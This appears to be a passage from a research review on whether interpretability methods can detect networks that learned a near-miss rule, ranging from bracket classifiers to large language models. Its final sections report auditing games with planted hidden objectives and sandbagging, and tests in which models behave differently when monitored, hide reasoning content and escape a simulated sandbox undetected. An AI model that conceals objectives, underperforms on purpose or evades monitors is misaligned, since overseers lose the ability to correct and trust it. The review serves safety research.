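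They searched for explanations in two ways. Starting from the network, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had an average of 536 interpretations in which every neuron acts as a logic gate, for a total of about 45,500. Starting from formulas, they tried only two and found 159 ways to match them to neurons with perfect interchange accuracy, with some for each formula.

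As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between a formula and the neurons, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

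Preferring simpler explanations did not narrow the candidates to one. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether researchers need a single explanation at all, since an explanation could be good enough if it helps to predict or control the network. They also suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

This makes the planted program a less reliable answer key for specially trained networks. Perfect interchange accuracy shows that the program is a valid explanation, but a circuit finder with a low score may have found another valid one. Strict training probably removes some alternatives by preventing parts of the network that the program doesn't use from affecting the output, though Gupta and colleagues did not count how many remain.

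The result is less damaging for a detector that only has to identify which rule a network follows. All 45,500 interpretations of the XOR network give the same answers to all four inputs, so they differ only in how they explain its computation of XOR. For such a detector, differences between explanations matter only if they lead to different predictions for some input. Counting and nesting predict different answers for some bracket strings, but both could pass as explanations of a bracket classifier on ordinary strings. A detector that must name one rule should therefore compare the predictions of all the passing explanations on unfamiliar strings. If the predictions conflict, there is no basis for choosing one explanation until someone runs the network on a string where they differ.

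### Comparing two networks without stating their rule

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid naming a rule altogether. Their method, published in March 2026, estimates whether two networks share an interpretation:

1. Make a variant of the first network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Check whether the variant's internal activations are more similar to those of the first network or the second, allowing for any linear transformation.
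3. Do the same with a variant of the second network, and repeat many times.

If the two networks work the same way, each variant should be equally likely to resemble either one, and the score, called congruity, is close to 1. If every variant resembles its own original more closely, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They used Gupta and colleagues' technique to train 100 networks on each program, each reaching at least 96% accuracy. Networks that followed the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the sentence-completion task with names, average congruity was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia language models, compared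 with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

Congruity could be used as a detector by comparing a suspect network with one known to follow the intended rule. But all six programs are correct, so the experiment shows only that congruity can distinguish between different correct methods, not that it can tell correct rules from incorrect ones. The detector would flag a correct network that counts if the reference network sorts. It might well miss the bracket check with the wrong threshold, which shares almost every step with the correct version.

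### A blind test with planted near-miss rules

None of these studies planted near-miss rules in networks and then scored detectors whose users did not know which networks had them. Researchers have run blind tests with objectives planted in large language models, but a bracket version would have a more exact answer key. It could work like this:

1. Write several correct bracket programs, including one that reads from left to right and one that reads from right to left, so that an unusual method is not itself a sign of a wrong rule.
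2. Write near-miss versions that only count, that also check the first symbol, that use the wrong threshold or that fail beyond a certain depth.
3. Make many networks from each program, some by compiling and some by strict training with distinguishing inputs labelled according to the planted rule.
4. Run every network on all 2.1 million bracket strings of up to 20 symbols and discard any that depart from their program. For the depth rule, set the limit low enough to show within that length.
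5. Give the networks, in random order, to a separate team that may use only ordinary strings. For each network, the team records a suspicion score and the rule it thinks the network follows.
6. Reveal the programs, then calculate precision, recall and AUROC separately for each near-miss rule.

The design would have to avoid accidental clues about which program a network follows. A program that only counts needs fewer parts than one that checks nesting, so a detector could succeed by measuring the size of the circuit. Padding some programs with steps that don't change their output would prevent this. The networks should also have the same depth and training settings, so that a detector can't tell them apart by those alone.

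Gupta and colleagues usually needed between one and eight hours on a single graphics processor to train a network, so training 100 networks would take at most about 800 processor-hours, a modest amount of compute.

A good score might still not carry over to networks that learn a wrong rule by accident. The planted counters would have been trained to accept strings like `())(`, while Li and colleagues' counters were never trained on such strings, so the two could represent them quite differently. The team should therefore also receive some networks trained in the ordinary way on ambiguous data, even though the labels for these networks would again have to come from the networks' answers.

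## How far the results carry over to large language models

Developers don't train large language models to classify bracket strings, but the models have to close brackets correctly when they write code. Researchers can therefore study a similar skill in small networks and in pretrained language models. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied why seven language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters make bracket errors. Their results suggest that several parts of a model contribute to its choice of bracket, somewhat like a vote, rather than one learned rule determining it.

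### Reliable and unreliable components vote together

The seven models are Pythia-6.9b, Llama2-7b, CodeLlama-7b and four sizes of GPT-2. Language models read and write text in chunks called tokens, and these models have a separate token for each run of one, two, three or four closing brackets. After `print(str(str(457`, for example, a model has to choose `)))` over the other three. For each of the four answers, Rai and colleagues generated 650 prompts that differ only in the three-digit number, and set 150 of them aside for testing.

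All seven models were always right when the prompt needed one or two brackets. Most did badly on three and four, and the four GPT-2 models got every four-bracket prompt wrong.

To find the cause, Rai and colleagues treated a model's score for each token as a sum of contributions from its attention heads and individual neurons. They looked at each component's contribution in isolation and checked which of the four tokens it raised the most. The table counts the heads that favoured the right token on at least 70% of the prompts for a given answer:

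| Model | All heads | Reliable for one answer | For two | For three | For all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 38 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 1,024 | 23 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama2-7b | 1,024 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 1,024 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The last head in the table was right almost 100% of the time for all four answers, while CodeLlama as a whole averaged 96%. The head mainly attends to the first function name whose bracket is still open. A single neuron can't do as well, because it can only raise or lower a fixed set of tokens. One CodeLlama neuron raises `)` when its activity is negative and raises both `)))` and `))))` when it is positive, so it can't raise one of the longer runs without the other. Almost no component raised a token only when that token was right.

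Unreliable heads can therefore outweigh a reliable one. Suppose the right answer is `))))`, one reliable head adds 2 points to its score, and ten unreliable heads each add 0.3 points to the score of `)))`. The wrong token wins by 3 points to 2. Multiplying the reliable head's contribution by 1.6 makes the right token win by 3.2 to 3.

Rai and colleagues' steering method, RASteer, does this systematically by ranking components by how many answers they are reliable for and how selectively they raise the right token. It then multiplies the contributions of the top-ranked ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four brackets. Amplifying 60 heads brought every model to about 100% on all four answers, except GPT-2 Small on four brackets. Amplifying neurons helped little or not at all.

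These gains are less dramatic than they look, because the test prompts for one answer are nearly identical, so a small shift in the scores can turn 150 failures into 150 successes. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may exaggerate the method's effect. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, amplifying 20 heads raised Llama2's score from 11.6% to 17.1%, or nine more problems solved. CodeLlama solved one fewer and Pythia one more, a change of 0.6 points each. On arithmetic, the method raised Pythia's accuracy at multiplication from 14% to 35%, but GPT-2 XL still got every addition wrong.

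Rai and colleagues also ranked heads with a standard circuit finder, which looks for every head that matters to the task, not just those that act directly on the output. Amplifying the heads it selected worked about as well in models with over a billion parameters but failed in most of the smaller ones. In GPT-2 Medium, adding five heads from the circuit to the ten that RASteer had selected cut accuracy from about 100% to 4%, which shows that a component can matter to a task without being a good place to intervene.

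The closest parallel among the small networks is Ahuja and colleagues' grammar model, which usually broke the intended rule even though it contained a mechanism that implemented the rule perfectly. The pretrained models also showed redundancy. In Pythia, amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads brought accuracy to about 100%. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure, in which a model computes a value and moments later fails to report it, although the value is still in the context.

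The GPT-2 errors may not be misgeneralization. The model is wrong on every four-bracket prompt, which suggests a systematic cause, but Rai and colleagues did not look for a rival rule that would predict the wrong answers. If the output depends on the nearly balanced contributions of dozens of heads, there may be no short rule to find. The ranking also uses labelled prompts of the kind the model gets wrong, so it can help repair a fault only after someone has found it.

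### Predicting wrong answers from causal features

Huang and colleagues tried to predict errors in Llama-3-8B-Instruct without using any examples of wrong answers. In one of their tasks, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two given amounts. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Write down what a correct solution has to compute, such as whether the price is above the lower bound.
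2. On inputs that the model answers correctly, find the directions in its activations that carry this quantity. Copying the activations along these directions from one input to another should change the answer as the solution predicts.
3. Run the model on a new input and copy its activations along these directions into runs on several inputs that the model is known to answer correctly.
4. If the answers in those runs consistently become what the new input's value implies, predict that the model's answer to the new input is right.

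Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence in its own answer and with a probe trained on examples of right and wrong answers. Each pair of numbers below gives the AUROC on familiar inputs, then the AUROC after a change that should not affect the right answer. Where they tried several variants of a method, the scores come from the better ones.

| Task | Change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
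|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price within a range | different currency | 0.80, 0.63 | 0.96, 0.63 | 0.91, 0.86 |
| Missing name in a sentence | different language | 0.94, 0.77 | 0.82, 0.61 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Recalling facts | different worked examples | 0.84, 0.74 | 0.90, 0.86 | 0.92, 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam | distracting text added | 0.81, 0.77 | 0.80, 0.69 | 0.79, 0.81 |
| Following an instruction | rephrased prompt | 0.68, 0.74 | 0.94, 0.65 | 0.92, 0.77 |

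On familiar inputs, the probe beats counterfactual simulation on three of the five tasks. After the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tried, the probe loses most of its advantage over guessing in several cases, while counterfactual simulation is the best method in eight. An experimenter who chose a detector by its score on familiar inputs would often choose the wrong one. On the familiar exam questions, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than the model's own confidence, probably because nobody knows what computation questions about law and algebra have in common.

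This is good evidence that internal signs can predict behaviour on new inputs in a model with 8 billion parameters, but weaker evidence about near-miss rules. An experimenter who applied the method to a network that only counts brackets would find directions that carry "the totals are equal" on ordinary strings, and every swap would work. The network computes that quantity just as reliably on `())(`, so the method would predict that its wrong answer is right. Counterfactual simulation detects a loss of competence, where a familiar mechanism breaks down, but it would miss a wrong mechanism that works perfectly.

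Huang and colleagues' data contain a hint of this. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it was correct, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its answer is right.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) comes closer to the formal-language experiments because it uses generated maths problems in which every correct intermediate step is known. It reports that many of a small model's errors begin with an incorrect internal representation of which quantities are needed or can already be computed. Probes revealed some of these errors before the model wrote its first step. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also computed unnecessary quantities, but this similarity in behaviour doesn't show whether their internals are similar too.

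Other detectors make no assumption about the task. Ghasemabadi (2025) trained a small add-on network to predict whether a language model's answer is correct from its hidden states and attention. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) measures how far attention is from uniform, and finds extreme departures more often in wrong answers. No single head position was useful in all three models, which is unsurprising because head positions in different models need not correspond. But most of the signal comes from many scattered heads, which suggests that a large model may have nothing as simple as one violation-tracking head.

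### A specific failure predicted from attention

Large models also learn to count the characters in a line of text, another task with an exact rule, without being taught it separately. In text with a fixed line width, a new line has to start before the first word that would exceed the limit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In its main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Counting the space before the word, "tin" would fit, bringing the line to 46, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51.

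The model counts the characters since the last line break, compares the count with the width of earlier lines, and compares the remaining space with the length of the word it would write next. Replacing the part of the activations that carries the count changed where the model broke the line, so the model uses the count.

The heads involved in counting normally attend to the previous line break, which marks where to start. Gurnee and colleagues searched a wider range of text for other things these heads attend to, and found the symbol pair `@@`. It appears in listings of changes to computer code, where the count might sensibly start somewhere other than the line break. They inserted `@@` into the example about aluminium without changing the line's length. The heads then attended to both `@@` and the line break, which disrupted the model's prediction of a new line.

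As a control, they inserted 180 different two-character sequences at the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. The few sequences that had a large effect were mostly related to code or used as separators. Many of these also drew the attention of the counting heads, which supports the explanation.

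This is the closest these large-model studies come to a near-miss rule. "Count from the last line break, or from `@@`" would agree with the intended rule on almost all ordinary text, and may even work better in listings of code changes. As with Zhang and colleagues' shortcut for binary numbers, the explanation pointed to a specific input that would cause trouble, and a single run could check it. But Gurnee and colleagues tested the 180 sequences on only one prompt, and they do not estimate how many of the model's line-break errors their account would predict.

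The analysis also took a great deal of expert work. The researchers first tried probes and activation patching, but made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent separately. They then learned what to look for from a dictionary of 10 million features.

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested whether the tidy representation of character counts also appears for four other quantities, including bracket depth, in models from the Gemma-2 and Qwen3 families. It appeared for quantities that a model can work out from the current token, but the representation was more complicated or incoherent when the model has to combine information from several positions.

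### Sparse features and unfamiliar inputs

The features that helped Gurnee and colleagues came from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Such features may not make good detectors on new data. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognize harmful requests. Ordinary linear probes still worked on requests unlike those in training, but probes restricted to a few autoencoder features did clearly worse.

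Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use the autoencoder differently, as a gauge of how unfamiliar an input is. If x is the model's activation, x̂ the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and zᵢ the strength of feature i, their "energy score" is

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the autoencoder's training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. A feature active on half of the examples has a weight of zero, while one active on 1% of them has a weight of log 99, or about 4.6. The score is therefore high when the autoencoder reconstructs the activation badly or represents it with rare features.

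Suresh and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 on children's stories without typing errors. When they put an error into every word of a story, the number of active features rose by nearly 30%. In larger models, typing errors in only 5% of the words lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano.

The two results are compatible, since detecting that an input is unusual is easier than working out what it means. A high energy score doesn't show which rule a model will apply. The string `)(` could get equally high scores from a network that counts brackets and one that checks nesting. The score could still help find inputs that might distinguish between rival rules when nobody has a list of those rules.

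### Detecting an error without being able to correct it

RASteer succeeded on brackets, but Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpretability without actionability* that, on a medical task, finding the right information inside a model left much of the work of fixing its errors undone. They gave two language models 400 patient messages and case descriptions, of which physicians had judged 144 hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct recognized only 65 of the 144, yet a linear probe on its activations distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

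Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing the models' activations. The first two rows are for Steerling-8B, a model built around labelled medical concepts, and the others are for Qwen:

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress hazard-related concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
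| Fix sparse-autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patch activations at one layer | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Add a "truthfulness" direction, moderate strength | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Add the same direction, high strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Only the last intervention helped on balance, and it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The autoencoder features had zero effect, but this may reflect the intervention more than the method in general. Basu and colleagues trained the autoencoder on only about 63,000 tokens, and fixing random features had no effect either.

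The probe's score probably overstates how much information about hazards Qwen's activations carry. Physicians wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards. The other half are real messages, including 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A probe that only distinguished the invented cases from the real ones would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The actual score is well above that, so the activations must carry information beyond the source of each case. But comparing 98% inside the model with 45% outside it is unfair, partly because the first figure is an AUROC and the second is a detection rate.

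The result is more encouraging for detecting errors than for correcting them. One could run the probe alongside the model and flag every case where the probe indicates a hazard and the model does not. This requires a set of correctly labelled cases, as RASteer did. Errors on the bracket task were also much easier to correct, because there is one right token and all the prompts have the same form, whereas Qwen had to write a free-text response.

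### Audits of models with a planted objective

All the large-model studies so far predict or repair individual answers. In an auditing game, investigators try to find out what a whole model has learned to pursue, which is closer to the question about bracket classifiers. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the reward models that developers use to score responses, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

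Three of the four teams found it. These three had access to the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

The teams with deeper access did better, but the successful teams also had the training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of looking inside the network. All four teams investigated the same model and knew they were looking for something. Three successes out of four therefore don't show how often such teams would detect hidden objectives across many models, or how often they would raise false alarms on models that have none.

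The UK government's AI Security Institute ran an auditing game in 2025 to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. In such games, the experimenters know what they trained a large model to do, which gives them something like ground truth. It is less exact than a bracket rule, because training can leave the model with a partial or altered version of the planted objective, and no program can work out what the objective requires on every input.

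### The case for learning from small networks

A single small network is enough to refute a general claim about networks. Weiss and colleagues' email network got a perfect score on 2,000 held-out strings but accepted the invalid address `25.net`, so such a score doesn't prove that a network has learned the rule. Ahuja and colleagues' grammar model is a counterexample to the claim that a network follows the intended rule if it contains a mechanism for it. Anyone who wants to exempt large models from these conclusions needs a reason why greater size removes the problem.

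In the second case, it evidently does not. Amplifying certain attention heads in GPT-2 XL could raise its accuracy to about 100% on three and four brackets, but without amplification it got every one of those prompts wrong. The counterexample therefore holds in a model with 1.5 billion parameters as well as in a small grammar model.

In their November survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) connect current work on circuits in language models to attempts in the 1990s to extract automata from recurrent networks. They say it is unclear whether current methods are enough to deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss, and they list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk. Formal languages make it easy to find out when an explanation creates false confidence, because the experimenter can check the explanation against the rule that defines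 the language.

However, a counterexample shows only that something can go wrong, not how often it does, and a tool that fails on small networks may work on large ones. Sparse autoencoders did poorly on Menon and colleagues' bracket models, but a similar tool gave Gurnee and colleagues the clues they needed in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the representations were so clear because the model does the task very well and the task is common in its training data. If so, a two-layer network trained on an artificially ambiguous data set may be harder to interpret than its size suggests.

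Warnings about what evidence can prove therefore carry over to large language models better than findings about how well particular tools work. Detection rates carry over least well. An AUROC of 0.73 for bracket classifiers applies only to those classifiers, and Wang and Murfet showed that changing the mix of training strings changes even how many of them learn the nesting rule.

### Missing rivals, populations and labels

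Li and colleagues wrote down two rules in advance but found 18 networks that followed a third. For an aim such as "give helpful and honest advice", nobody can list every rule that nearly matches it, let alone generate an input that distinguishes each one from the intended aim. If the list is short, a detector that finds no sign of the listed rules may provide little assurance that the model learned the intended one.

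Large language models perform some tasks with exact rules, such as closing brackets and breaking lines. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan propose another task, in which a model counts repeated symbols until it fails. The right answer is known at every length, so the test can help distinguish a model that applies a rule from one that imitates familiar examples. But a model that counts correctly could still misgeneralize on every task where people worry about misgeneralization.

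The second obstacle is the number of models. Li and colleagues had 270 networks to compare. A developer of large models usually has one finished model of each generation, so they can't compare models to learn which kind of head goes with which rule. Huang and colleagues and Basu and colleagues get around this by using many inputs to one model. Their methods learn what the model's right answers look like, or how they differ from its wrong ones, on inputs whose answers are already known. These methods don't show how the model would have looked if it had learned a different rule.

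An experimenter could create a population of large models by fine-tuning 100 copies of one pretrained model on Li and colleagues' ambiguous bracket strings, each with a different random seed. The exact rule would still be known, so distinguishing strings could be used to label the copies. If attention on ordinary strings still predicted the labels, the detector would have carried over to a large network with a long training history. If it did not, that would be strong evidence against relying on the detector there. The experiment would need only modest compute for a model with a few billion parameters.

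The third obstacle is getting correct labels, which matters most when the model rarely errs. A short program can correctly label every string of brackets, but Basu and colleagues needed three physicians to agree on each invented case and a list of keywords to decide what the model had answered. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are bad and that the graders wrongly mark 1% of the good ones as bad. About half of the answers labeled bad are then good. A perfect detector would appear to have a recall of about 50%, and a detector that had learned to reproduce the graders' mistakes would appear to do better.

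### Whether a rule can stand for an objective

More fundamentally, a bracket classifier's rule may have nothing to do with goals. A network that only counts brackets meets Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization if we treat "accept exactly the strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets" as a goal.

A classifier only gives one answer per input. It never has to choose between ways of reaching a goal, recover from an obstacle or give up one thing for another, and these are the situations that can show an objective is more than a description of outputs. In CoinRun, the agent's skill at dodging obstacles is distinct from where it is heading. A detector has less to separate in a counting network, because the skill of counting and the rule "equal totals" are nearly the same thing.

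The classifiers are therefore a reasonable model of how ambiguous training leads to a wrong rule, but a poor model of what a wrong objective looks like inside a system that plans. Violation-tracking heads appear at one position in a string of at most 40 symbols. An objective that guides an agent through a long task might leave traces at thousands of positions, or no trace visible at any single position. The route models are an intermediate case because they have a destination, and Beckmann and colleagues could change the model's turn towards it by editing its internal representation of position. A route model trained on data that fit two different destinations equally well would be a better test for detectors of wrong objectives than another bracket classifier, and the true automaton would still supply the labels.

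### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a bracket classifier, a large model might behave well because somebody is checking. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, models sometimes perform differently when they are being monitored.

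Newer models also leave fewer traces for a monitor that reads their written reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

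In another test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off.

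One can describe the difficulty in the terms of the bracket task by taking "follow the intended rule whenever the input looks like a test" as the near-miss rule. This rule agrees with the intended rule on every test that the model recognizes as one, however many there are. An input that distinguishes the two rules has to look like real use and call for a different action under each rule. Finding such an input is harder than finding `)(`, because the experimenter must also know what the model treats as a sign of testing.

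Detectors that look inside a model have an advantage here, at least in principle. Li and colleagues' attention detector needs only ordinary strings, so it doesn't depend on finding inputs that reveal which rule the network learned. But they scored it against labels based on the networks' answers to distinguishing strings. If a model recognizes those strings as a test and answers them correctly, it will be labeled "follows the intended rule", and a detector that flags it will be scored as wrong. Planted objectives avoid part of this problem because the label depends on how the experimenters trained the model, not on its answers.
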